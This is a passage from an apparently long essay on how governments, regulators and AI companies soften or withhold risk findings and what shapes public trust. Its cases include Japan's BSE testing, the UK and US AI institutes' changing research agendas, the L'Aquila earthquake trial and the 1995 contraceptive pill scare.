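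OpenAI and Anthropic did not name an affected algorithm. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods, and Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they have also restricted access to the research. The public therefore cannot check the assurance given by the two companies that made the discovery.

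The case for secrecy is much stronger here than it was in New York. A method for breaking encryption is among the clearest information hazards, and defenders need time to replace vulnerable systems. Whether to name the affected algorithm is a harder decision than whether to withhold the method, because attackers would learn where to look and defenders would learn what to replace first. Bitcoin's owners have an interest in knowing, since the signatures that authorise payments depend on one particular kind of mathematics, and the statement leaves open whether that kind is affected.

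The word "immediate" could also mislead, because someone can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, once a way to decrypt them becomes available. The assurance may be right about a bank payment made this week but offer little comfort about a medical record or diplomatic cable sent the same day.

The companies' plans are more informative than their assurance. They had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now but will do it by the first half of 2027, and will finish their critical systems earlier. A company that thought the weaknesses trivial would be unlikely to take on that expense and disruption. They also urged everyone else to hurry. A statement written only to reassure would have left that advice out, as the EPA's releases left out the advice to hire trained cleaners. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research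 presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption is imminent, but also noted the advice to move faster.

Both companies sell AI to customers who would dislike a panic, but nothing in the public record suggests that this affected the wording. The Rupture Brief reports that the companies will not give exact dates for their discoveries, a small omission that secrecy explains less well than it explains the others. The dates might reveal how capable their unreleased models were at a given time, which is a commercial secret. But an attacker would gain little from knowing whether a company found a weakness in June or October, and everyone else could use the dates to judge whether the companies had reported it as "promptly" as they wrote.

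## What gets studied and what does not

If nobody studies a risk, the body has no results to withhold or reword, and none that could leak. Its officials can then truthfully say that they know of no evidence of harm.

Wanting to keep the public calm can distort a research agenda. Managers may refuse to fund a question because the answer might alarm people, or they may fund a test because it will almost certainly come out clean. Suppose a laboratory has money for only one of two studies: a search for a hazard that has a 30% chance of existing, or a repeat of a check that 999 samples in 1,000 pass. The search could change what people do and the repeated check probably would not, but almost all of the check's results would be reassuring.

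### Studies that nobody did

In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase to mean research that nobody funds or finishes, although campaigners or other civic groups think it would benefit many people. In one of their cases, people living near chemical plants in Louisiana sampled the air themselves because they doubted official assurances that it was safe. Many official limits are averages over periods from an hour to a year, which can hide short bursts of pollution.

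Calling a study "undone" implies that someone should do it, and people disagree about whether anyone should. Some studies may also be impossible. When American and Canadian regulators assessed chlorinated chemicals one at a time, critics replied that there were tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of them, too many for any programme to finish. In such cases, a promise of more research can reassure people by implying that someone will eventually have the answer.

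The sociologist Linsey McGoey writes about "strategic ignorance", the ways people make use of what nobody knows, for example to escape blame after a disaster. An official can benefit from a gap in knowledge without having caused it. The minister who told Parliament in 1989 that there was "no evidence" of BSE spreading to humans was relying on a gap that nobody could yet have filled.

It is hard to prove why a study never happened, especially if nobody proposed it and there is no record of a cancellation. Frickel and colleagues describe interviews with scientists about topics they avoided. Some alcohol researchers wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but avoided the question because supporters of lifelong abstinence considered it taboo. The researchers made these decisions privately, and the pressure came from outside groups rather than from a government that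 wanted calm.

It is easier to find out what a body paid for than what it left unstudied. In the fullest example, Japan spent almost twelve years testing cattle too young for the test to work.

### Every cow in Japan

Japan confirmed its first case of BSE on 10 September 2001. From 18 October, inspectors tested every animal slaughtered for food, whatever its age.

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare later gave two reasons. Inspectors had trouble determining an animal's age, and the public was very worried that tested and untested beef would be on sale together. In December 2003, farmers had to start keeping records that traced each animal, so the first reason lost most of its force and the public's worry was the main reason left.

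Japanese has separate words for safety in the sense of a low risk of harm (*anzen*) and the peace of mind of someone who feels safe (*anshin*). Good safety measures often provide both, but tests on young cattle did a good deal to reassure people and very little to reduce the risk of harm.

*Bridging the gap between BSE risk assessment and consumer perception* (Kadohira, Hill and colleagues, 2011) reports that the misfolded proteins that cause BSE usually take five or six years to build up in the brain, and that tests detect them only from about six months before an animal shows symptoms. An infected animal slaughtered at 20 months will therefore almost always pass. If a test caught one in 100 such animals, a negative result would leave the chance of infection at about 99% of what it was before the test.

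By March 2005, laboratories had tested about 4.27 million cattle and found 12 infected. The two youngest were steers aged 21 and 23 months. Their brainstems contained between a 500th and a 1,000th as much of the abnormal protein as those of other infected cattle. No animal aged 20 months or younger had tested positive.

### The finding of 2005

These figures come from the Food Safety Commission's *Food Safety Risk Assessment Related to Measures Against Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* (2005). The commission, which assesses food risks for the ministries that manage them, had to predict what would happen if inspectors stopped testing cattle aged 20 months or less. It concluded that the risk to human health would rise no higher than "very low".

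Its experts first estimated that between 3 and 14 cattle born each year under the new feed rules might be infected, and that about two-thirds of these would test positive. In European data, one positive animal in 250 was three years old. Applying that share, they estimated between 0.008 and 0.036 detectable cases a year among cattle under three, or one every 28 to 125 years. Using Japan's own data, in which two of the 12 infected cattle were under three, they got between 0.3 and 1.5 cases a year, roughly 40 times as many. They acknowledged how much the result depended on those two steers. Both ranges would be lower for cattle of 20 months or less.

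Removing the brain, spinal cord and other risky tissues from cattle protected people far more than testing the animals did. The National Institute of Animal Health's *Assessment of the impact of cattle testing strategies on human exposure* (2005) used a model in which removal cut the infectivity reaching consumers from an infected animal by 95%. Testing reduced the rest by the same amount whichever of the age limits inspectors used.

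In October 2004, three years into blanket testing, 115 of 160 slaughterhouses still practised pithing, in which workers push a rod into a stunned animal's brain to stop it kicking. This can force brain tissue into the blood and onto the meat. The government did not make a ban compulsory until April 2009, according to Iwate Prefecture's *BSEスクリーニング検査対象月齢の見直しについて* (2013), a briefing on the testing rules.

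Officials were also slow to test the cattle most likely to have BSE, those that die on farms or show nervous symptoms. By early 2005 Japan had found four cases in about 140,000 tests on such animals, a rate roughly ten times that among slaughtered cattle. Japan began testing all dead cattle over 24 months old only in April 2004, once every prefecture had the facilities. The Food Safety Commission complained that the delay had made it difficult to tell how common BSE was and had greatly affected its assessment. These tests may have come second because shoppers had little reason to care about cattle that nobody would eat. A shortage of laboratories could also explain the delay, though the slaughterhouse tests had started within weeks.

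There was a reasonable case for testing young cattle, at least at first, because the two steers were a surprise and Europe had no test data for cattle of 20 months or less. The commission's report recorded the criticism that if everyone stopped testing young animals, nobody could later check whether the assumptions about them were right.

Those who wanted to end the tests had motives of their own. Japan had banned American beef after a BSE case in the United States, and two members of the expert committee suspected that the proposed age limit was connected to reopening that trade. The ministry replied that its purpose was scientific rationality. In December 2005, four months after the domestic rule changed, Japan readmitted American and Canadian beef from cattle aged 20 months or less. The suspicion was reasonable, though the matching age limits don't prove that trade drove the assessment.

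### Why nobody stopped

On 1 August 2005 Japan's national government limited compulsory testing for mad-cow disease to cattle of 21 months or more. The Cattle Site's *Japan ends blanket testing for mad-cow disease* (2005) reported that day that all the local governments, which ran the inspections, kept testing every animal. The subsidy for testing young cattle ended in the summer of 2008. The Dairy Site's *Local Japanese Agencies Continue BSE Testing Alone* reported that all 77 inspection stations planned to carry on, against the health ministry's advice.

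The Cattle Site's *Real Value of Japan's One Trillion Yen BSE Tests* summarises a newspaper debate from that November. Harumi Takahashi, the governor of Hokkaido, argued that consumers' peace of mind was of the utmost importance. Hideaki Karaki, a professor emeritus at the University of Tokyo, replied that blanket testing was a ploy to reassure them, and that it had misled people into thinking the tests worked on young cattle. He had called this belief the "blanket testing myth" in *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) in Japan* (2007). In surveys near Sapporo between 2003 and 2005, only 28% of respondents knew that the tests could not detect BSE in cattle under 20 months.

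Local officials also had to consider what other prefectures were doing, because a prefecture that stopped BSE testing alone would have been the only one selling untested beef. By 2013, not wanting to stand out had become a reason to stop. In Mie Prefecture's *三重県における牛海綿状脳症（BSE）対策について*, officials worried that if Mie kept testing after everyone else had stopped, people would think its cattle were infected. Local businesses didn't object to stopping as long as the whole country stopped at once.

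The health ministry therefore asked every local government to end blanket testing together in July 2013, when the national age limit for testing rose to 48 months (The Japan Times' *BSE tests on 48-month cattle to end* (2013) reported the request that April). The request worked, and the number of tests fell from 90,807 in June to 18,447 in July. Aichi Prefecture's *牛の BSE 全頭検査の見直しについて* explained to residents that beef was safe because of the feed ban and the removal of risky tissue, and that testing now checked whether the feed ban was working. The Food Safety Commission could have given residents much the same explanation eight years earlier. According to the review *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy*, the commission found in 2016 that ending slaughterhouse testing for cattle of every age would raise no concern for human health.

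By the end of July 2013, inspectors had carried out about 14.36 million tests and found 21 infected cattle, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Estimates of the cost differ widely. USMEF, the American meat exporters' federation, wanted easier access to the Japanese market, and speakers at its events in 2008 put the cost at 1 trillion yen, or about $10 billion. Masae Wada of a Japanese housewives' federation, who supported the tests, gave a figure of 2,000 yen per animal, which comes to about 29 billion yen for all 14.36 million. Her figure may leave out staff and laboratories, but the exporters' figure would mean at least 70,000 yen per test, which is hard to believe unless it includes much more than testing.

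### Did the tests bring customers back?

The best defence of blanket testing is that it saved the beef market. The average household's monthly beef purchases fell from about 850 grams before the first case to about 330 grams at the lowest point. By autumn 2002 they had recovered to about 600 grams, and nearly as many households bought beef as before. Kadohira and colleagues report these figures although they consider blanket testing a waste of money. If testing did cost 2,000 yen per animal, it would have been a cheap way to keep thousands of farms in business.

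The effect of testing is hard to isolate because the government introduced three measures in October 2001. Besides testing, it ordered slaughterhouses to remove and burn risky tissue, and banned meat and bone meal from feed. Every prefecture began testing at the same time, so there was no untested region to compare. Beef sales were still down 70% by the end of November, six weeks after testing began, according to McCluskey (2005), and scares also fade by themselves. Testing probably helped, since shoppers who mistrusted the government could at least trust a laboratory result, but nobody knows how much.

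Even if the tests were worth their cost in 2001, that doesn't justify continuing them until 2013. By then many people believed that beef was safe because of the tests, so ending them would look like removing a protection. At four public meetings in Hokkaido in 2007, about 77% of participants wanted the tests to continue, though only 51 of the 250 attended as consumers. Government staff who favoured testing argued that it cost less than educating the public.

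Here the assessors published their finding, and the wish for calm affected what governments paid for. The motive is much clearer than in MAFF's late experiments on scrapie, because Japanese officials openly gave the public's feelings as a reason.

### What AISI no longer promises to study

When the UK government founded its AI institute in 2023, it listed four areas for early evaluations and expected the list to grow. One, societal impacts, included biased outputs, discrimination, privacy, and effects on democracy. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the renamed institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

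The table compares the first plan with the examples of research areas that the AI Security Institute has listed on its website since it was renamed.

| Early evaluations planned in 2023 | Closest research areas on the later website |
|---|---|
| Cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, disinformation | Cyber misuse; human influence |
| Bias, discrimination, privacy, psychological effects, democracy | Human influence; societal resilience |
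| Safeguards and security | Safeguards |
| Loss of control | Alignment; control; autonomy |

Bias no longer appears in the institute's short list of examples, but some of the work on society remains. The institute still asks how AI could change people's views and how society can withstand AI's spread through critical sectors. A topic's absence from such a short list is also weak evidence that the institute has abandoned it. The list also omits chemical and biological weapons, which the government named as a priority in February 2025.

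A wish for economic growth is a more plausible explanation for this change than a wish to keep people calm. Findings of bias might slow the use of AI in hiring or public services, and the title of the February announcement promised to "unleash growth". Ministers who wanted to keep people calm would have first cut research on loss of control, the most frightening subject on the list, but AISI devotes three of its seven example areas to it.

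A shortage of staff is not a very convincing explanation either, because the original plan was to add subjects as the institute grew. But good researchers are still hard to find, and another team on bias would have meant fewer people for other work.

There is a better case that officials honestly thought other risks mattered more. The founding paper committed the institute to research that universities and companies could not or would not do. It argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. The Ada Lovelace Institute and others were already working on AI's social effects. Someone who cared a great deal about discrimination could accept this division of labour, provided the others had the money and access to do their part.

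None of this explains why the government mentioned freedom of speech, which was not on the 2023 list of evaluations. Nobody had planned any such work, so the phrase was probably there to send a political message. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had attacked censorship and ideological bias in AI. The timing suggests that British ministers wanted to please the US government, though no known document confirms it. On balance, national-security priorities and foreign politics explain the change better than a wish to keep the public calm.

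### "Demonstrable" risks in the United States

In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to focus its security evaluations on "demonstrable risks". If that means risks that somebody has already demonstrated, the centre has little reason to look for new ones. In 1990 nobody had demonstrated that BSE could infect people, so a laboratory working under such a rule might not have investigated whether it could.

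But "demonstrable" can also mean that a test could show whether the risk is real. Under that reading the rule excludes only vague speculation, and a good experiment on whether a model resists being switched off would qualify. The statement doesn't mention loss of control by name. It includes work on "covert, malicious behavior", but in connection with the AI systems of America's adversaries. CAISI's staff could cite this text to defend a broad agenda, but so could a manager who wanted to block it.

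The terms offered to outside researchers had changed a few months earlier. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent the American institute's partners a new cooperation agreement that left out the old one's references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The old agreement had encouraged research into discrimination by AI models on the basis of race, gender, age or wealth. The new one made reducing "ideological bias" a priority and dropped work on labelling AI-made content and tracing where it came from.

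Party politics is the obvious explanation. The new administration replaced one concern about bias with another that its supporters cared about more, and Howard Lutnick's later complaint about censorship fits this. Evidence that popular chatbots lean politically would be unlikely to reassure the public. Security priorities fit the choice to test for weapons and cyber-attacks, which a Democratic administration would probably also have done, but they don't explain why the word "fairness" was removed. A lack of staff doesn't explain the removal either, because outside partners would have done much of the work.

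The agreement may have deterred some research without leaving any evidence that could be counted. A university group that wanted to stay on good terms with NIST could read the new text and decide not to propose a study of racial bias, much as the alcohol researchers avoided the subject of controlled drinking. NIST would have no record of that decision because it would never have received an application to refuse.

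### OpenAI's economists

The dispute at OpenAI is the closest example of an organisation being suspected of avoiding questions with alarming answers. The company has a commercial interest in reducing many people's fear that AI will take their jobs.

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that the staff would move to other teams. The economic researchers went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji.

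In December 2025 Wired, citing four unnamed people, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The report, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, linked this reluctance to the departure of at least two economic researchers. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. In a farewell message he described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

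OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but was also responsible for helping to solve the problems it raised. This is a fair principle for a company that sells the technology, but it could delay bad news for a long time, because researchers can usually measure job losses well before anyone knows how to prevent them.

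The evidence for the allegation is limited. The trade press repeated it widely, but those articles all rest on Wired's report. The public has no list of studies that OpenAI blocked, and no draft to compare with a published version. Still, the allegation is stronger than a rumour, because Cunningham put his complaint in writing at the time, to colleagues who could judge whether it was true.

OpenAI's later publications count against a simple story of suppression. In April 2026 its economists released a study that rated 18% of jobs as being at high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. A company that wanted only to keep the public calm would not have published that number. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warned against "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact".

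The study was also useful for calming people. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* covered it and quoted Chatterji's view that exposure to AI is "too blunt a measure" of which jobs face disruption soon. He may well be right, because cheaper software can increase demand for programmers. Perhaps the criticism in December made the company more willing to publish, or perhaps it had been willing all along. We can't tell from the release of one worrying estimate whether the company withheld others.

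National security has no obvious bearing on this case. Lack of staff may have mattered a little, since a small team that loses two researchers will publish less. An honest disagreement is also quite possible, because early data on AI and employment are hard to interpret, and a cautious manager might hold back a frightening result in case it proved wrong. But the phrase "advocacy arm" suggests that at least one insider thought the company was also trying to influence policy. If so, the company would have wanted to calm the public in order to influence regulation and sell its products.

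Cunningham now works on measuring AI capabilities at METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. OpenAI has since started a programme in which academic economists join its research team part-time and lead their own projects, and it promises "support for independent inquiry". It matters whether these economists can publish a result the company dislikes without asking permission, because otherwise they may learn to avoid questions that could produce one.

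## How people respond to reassurance and to candour

Officials who soften a bad finding assume that people will feel calmer and will go on believing them. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and the results depend on what the reassurance is meant to achieve. For example, a message might persuade people to get vaccinated this year but make them trust the health service less next year.

### Vague and open messages about a vaccine

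Petersen and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison. They registered their predictions in advance and ran experiments with more than 13,000 people in representative samples of Americans and Danes. Some participants read a vague, reassuring description of a COVID-19 vaccine, while others read an open one that disclosed either good or bad features.

Openly sharing bad news about the vaccine made people less willing to take it, as officials tend to fear, but it increased their trust in the health authorities. A vague message did not make people more willing to take the vaccine either, and it reduced their trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

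This is still an awkward result for a health minister who needs people vaccinated within weeks, because the drawback of candour is immediate and the gain in trust may only matter later. Participants answered right after reading a single text, so the experiments can't show whether the extra trust would last or whether it would bring anyone back for the next vaccine.

Surveys from the pandemic support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* covers 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt key information was missing. But people who have already decided against a vaccine may look afterwards for a respectable reason to justify their decision. A German study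 based on in-depth interviews, *Deliberation, context, emotion and trust*, concluded that people need openness to trust the process, but that unsettling messages about side effects easily disturb them.

### Uncertainty in numbers and in words

Many officials believe that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

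In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the figure was 4.52 with the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The difference between the first two averages was too small to rule out chance.

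The table combines the results of all four online experiments and gives each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Compared with a bare figure | Uncertainty as a range | Uncertainty in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If we ranked 100 people who saw only the figure from least to most trusting of it, a typical person who also saw a range would rank about 44th, and a typical person who saw a verbal caveat would rank about 29th. Giving a range hardly changed people's trust in those who produced the figure.

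Small details of wording mattered more than the amount of uncertainty. Doubling the width of the range had no clear effect on how uncertain the figure seemed. Writing "an estimated 116,000" did not convey any uncertainty to readers, so the word "estimated" probably does not work as a caveat when officials rely on it. A range reduced trust in the number only when it was given without a central figure. In the fourth experiment, people who disliked immigration trusted migration figures less than others did, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty in the same way.

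In the BBC test, 1,531 readers of a real news story answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Those who also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it, and the statisticians behind it, as much as other readers did. The readers had chosen to take a survey and already thought well of the statisticians.

The result also holds for COVID-19, a more alarming subject than unemployment. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people statistics about the disease. Including a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

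These experiments concern facts about the present that somebody could in principle count. Warnings about AI mostly concern the future, where people are known to dislike uncertainty more, and an honest assessor may have no range to give. When the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that they were "highly uncertain", they used the kind of wording that reduced trust most in the experiments, though an invented range would have been worse. Where the institute does have counts, as in its cyber tests, the experiments suggest that publishing them would reduce trust very little.

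### Honest or incompetent?

Earlier American research was less encouraging. In *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, Johnson and Slovic (1995) reported three studies in Eugene, Oregon, each with between 180 and 272 participants. Participants read fictional news stories about an environmental hazard, some of which gave a range of risk estimates. They found that discussing uncertainty could make an agency seem honest to some people and incompetent to others, and that people's general attitudes to risk affected their reactions more than the presentation did.

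People also found low risk estimates, such as one in a million, less credible than high ones, such as one in a thousand. Johnson and Slovic treated their findings as provisional, but this one suggests that a very small estimate may not reassure worried people.

Later studies gave mixed results. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reports that in the first study a majority took a range as a sign of the government's honesty. In a similar follow-up, as many people disagreed as agreed. About a third thought the range made the government look less competent, and about 40% didn't believe it was telling the truth. A further analysis found that between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. Some people therefore respond badly to candour about uncertainty, but in that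 analysis more responded well.

### Trust lost and gained

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. If so, an agency that accepts a few doubters now may struggle to win them back later. Slovic reported a study in which 103 college students imagined living near a large nuclear power plant and rated how 45 possible news events would change their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust far more than good news raised it. The only event that raised it substantially was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

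The students were rating imaginary events, and nuclear power was already unpopular, but other researchers have found the same asymmetry elsewhere. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, and bad news again had a greater effect than good news. However, most British people already opposed such food, and people who expect the worst find bad news more convincing. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's initial trust also mattered. A scandal may therefore do less damage to an agency that people already trust.

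An agency should still report bad news, even when this could hurt its reputation. In Slovic's study, the events that damaged trust included failures and cover-ups by the plant's managers, and an agency that hides a failure risks losing trust over both. The loss of confidence after BSE followed years of categorical assurances.

### Do people panic?

Officials who hold back bad news often say they wanted to prevent panic. In *Panic*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2002) reviewed about 50 years of research and concluded that panic is rare. He defined panic as excessive fear that leads to reckless attempts to reach safety, often at other people's expense. People in disasters are usually terrified, but most stay fairly orderly and help those around them.

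Clarke quotes E. L. Quarantelli, co-founder of the Disaster Research Center in the United States, who could recall only "a very few marginal instances" of panic in nearly 700 field studies. American researchers found after the Second World War that there had been little chaos even in the bombed cities of Germany and Japan, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

A 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. Customers queued calmly at the side exits, and some began to scream and push only when smoke and flames entered the room. According to Clarke, more of them would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner. A calm announcement might therefore have made things worse.

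Clarke acknowledges that nobody has made a full survey of disasters, so the evidence that panic is rare isn't statistical. Most of his examples also involve an immediate physical danger, in which people can see both the threat and the neighbours who need help. Officials are often wrong to fear panic, but they may be right to fear a costly overreaction. Someone who reads about a possible danger in beef can stop buying it without panicking, and that may be quite sensible. But if a million families do it in the same week, they can bankrupt farmers over a hazard that turns out to be small.

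In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) proposed that officials and other powerful people can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They drew examples from their research on the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. During those attacks, officials withheld information from journalists because they feared widespread panic. The news coverage that followed was often shallow and contradictory, and the lack of information itself alarmed people. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and it would be hard to establish how often officials behave like this.

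### Sandman on hazard and outrage

Peter Sandman, an American specialist in risk communication, offers one explanation for why correct reassurances often fail. He separates a risk into hazard (how much harm it is likely to do) and outrage (how upset people are about it). Outrage depends on factors such as whether people chose the risk, can control it, consider it fair, and trust those in charge. A skier cheerfully accepts considerable danger but may be furious about a tiny amount of a chemical that a factory put in the drinking water without telling anyone.

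If the hazard is small and the outrage large, more data about the hazard probably won't help, because they don't address the grievance. The factory would do better to apologise and let residents choose who tests the water. If the hazard is large and people are indifferent, the task is to alarm them. AIHA's *Risk = Hazard + Outrage* describes Sandman as helping clients with that problem too.

Sandman and Lanard (2004), in *Crisis Communication I*, make "Don't over-reassure" their first piece of advice. They argue that people who are unsure how worried to be often become more alarmed when officials seem too soothing, because the listener supplies the worry that the speaker left out. If the truth turns out to be worse, the officials also lose credibility. A handout from a training DVD by the American Industrial Hygiene Association (2004) advises speakers always to use "unlikely" and "awful"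 together. It also advises them to be as reassuring as they can while still being "virtually certain" that reality won't turn out worse than they said.

*Fear of Fear* (Sandman and Lanard, 2003) describes "panic panic", the alarm officials feel when they wrongly believe the public is about to panic. It suggests that officials should accept fear as normal and give people something to do. In August 2003, for instance, Jeff Engel, a state epidemiologist in North Carolina, told reporters that "fear is appropriate" when a mosquito can kill, and explained how to avoid bites from mosquitoes that carry a rare brain infection. The local Wal-Mart sold out of insect repellent.

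Sandman had a commercial interest in this advice. He was a professor at Rutgers University until 1995, when he became a full-time consultant and earned his living telling organisations how to handle an upset public. Much of his evidence consists of cases like Engel's, which are persuasive but have no comparison group. A company could also use his methods to quieten justified anger without reducing the hazard. His advice against over-reassurance is more credible than the rest because many of his paying clients do not want to hear it, and Petersen's experiments partly support it.

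### Did the words at L'Aquila change what people did?

At L'Aquila, the complaint was that official reassurance had been too effective. Before the 2009 earthquake, Italy's civil protection department called its experts together to calm residents and threatened to prosecute the technician whose warning had leaked. Its deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that scientists kept assuring him that "it's a favorable situation because of the continuous discharge of energy", in Michael Lucibella's translation for the American Physical Society. On this view, every small tremor released some strain and made a large earthquake less likely. Prompted by a journalist, De Bernardinis also encouraged viewers to stop worrying and have a glass of wine.

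Several of the scientists said at the trial that the energy theory was wrong, but none had contradicted it in public. The theory doesn't appear in the minutes of the meeting. Lucibella reports some debate about whether De Bernardinis gave the interview before or after the meeting. If he gave it before, he can't have been passing on the meeting's conclusions.

Many families in L'Aquila traditionally left the house after a strong tremor and spent the night outdoors. On the night of 5 April two sizeable tremors shook the city, at about 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. Some people went out and others stayed in bed. The earthquake struck at 3.32 a.m.

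The prosecution argued that at least 29 of the 308 people who died had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. Its main evidence was a report by Antonello Ciccozzi, an anthropologist at the local university, who analysed the witnesses' testimony. According to Times Higher Education, he showed that certain images, including the "discharge of energy", had stuck in residents' minds. Ciccozzi (2014), in *Il terremoto dell'Aquila e il processo alla Commissione Grandi Rischi*, argues that the experts' authority led residents to set aside what the city had learned from centuries of earthquakes, and that this increased the number of deaths.

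This is plausible, but the evidence has weaknesses. Ciccozzi worked for the prosecution, and many of the witnesses were bereaved relatives recalling, after the disaster, why someone else had stayed indoors. After months of harmless tremors, some people would have stayed indoors regardless of what officials said. Nobody compared residents who had heard the interview with similar residents who had not, which would have been the best test.

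One family's case shows how hard it is to separate the causes. A tremor after midnight sent two parents and their daughter into the street. The parents followed civil protection staff's advice to go back to bed and died when the floor above collapsed, while their daughter slept in the car and survived. That advice almost certainly changed what the parents did, but it was given that night, not in the broadcast from the week before.

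The courts disagreed about the link. In 2012 the trial judge, Marco Billi, accepted it for all 29 victims and condemned the defendants' "conscious and uncritical" part in a media operation, according to Physics World. The appeal judges found a proven link only between De Bernardinis's words and the actions of some of the victims, according to *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*. They therefore upheld his conviction but overturned those of the six experts.

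Civil judges have been more sceptical. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports that an appeal court refused compensation to the families of seven young people because there was no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced them. In a separate case over a collapsed building, ANSA's *Shock after L'Aquila quake civil ruling blames victims* (2022) reports that a court put 30% of the blame on victims who had stayed inside after the two tremors. The judge called this "incautious", although a senior official had told the city less than a week before the earthquake that there was no danger.

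The reassurance probably kept some people indoors, but the figure of 29 is very uncertain, and the case against the statement doesn't depend on it. Sandman and Lanard (2012), in *Convicting and Maybe Imprisoning Scientists for Bad Risk Communication*, point out that experts who can't predict an earthquake can't predict its absence either. They suspect that the officials were so annoyed by the technician's false certainty that they responded with false certainty of their own. Their suggested message was that large earthquakes don't usually follow such tremors but sometimes do, and that there was no scientific reason to call people foolish for sleeping outside. This message would have left that local precaution in place with almost no downside.

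### The pill warning of October 1995

A true warning can also do serious harm. On 18 October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the government on drug risks, announced that seven brands of contraceptive pill carried about twice the risk of blood clots in the veins as older brands. About 1.5 million women were taking them. The committee wrote to doctors, but many heard the news from journalists before the letter arrived, and anxious patients soon telephoned them.

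"Twice the risk" is a relative risk, which compares one group with another but doesn't show how common the harm is. The absolute risk was small. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007), who study how people understand health statistics, explain that about one in 7,000 women on the older pills had a clot each year, and about two in 7,000 on the newer ones. The warning could therefore have given the increase as one extra clot a year for every 7,000 women on the newer pills. Both statements are true, but a woman who hears only that the risk is doubled may well imagine a much greater danger.

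Officials advised women not to stop taking the pill without seeing a doctor, but many stopped anyway, and some became pregnant. The number of abortions in England and Wales had been falling for several years but rose in 1996. Gigerenzer and colleagues estimate that the scare led to about 13,000 additional abortions and roughly as many extra births. The figure is uncertain because nobody knows how many abortions there would have been without the warning, and the yearly total kept rising for some time afterwards. But the 1996 rise came so soon after the announcement that the scare very probably caused much of it.

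By a rough calculation, the committee's warning would have prevented about 214 clots a year if 1.5 million women had all switched to the older pills (1,500,000 ÷ 7,000). One or two in every hundred such clots were fatal, so switching would have saved perhaps two to four lives. Pregnancy also causes clots, in about 60 of every 100,000 women by the figures of the time, so 26,000 unplanned pregnancies would have caused about 16. On clots alone, the warning could still have done more good than harm.

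However, Farmer and colleagues (2000) found no significant change in the rate of clots in British general-practice data, even though the newer brands' share of pill use had fallen from 53% to 14%. Later research has generally confirmed that the newer pills carry a higher risk, so the committee's finding was probably right. But the expected benefit was too small to show up clearly in the records, and thousands of women had an unwanted pregnancy.

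The pill scare is the best evidence for the view that a public body should consider how its findings will make people feel. Sir Richard Southwood's group had softened its warning about BSE in vaccines six years earlier because it feared this sort of reaction, and the scare shows that the fear was not foolish. It also counts against the advice to err on the alarming side when in doubt, which is sound only if the precautions people take are easy and safe, as sleeping in a car for a night usually is and giving up contraception is not.

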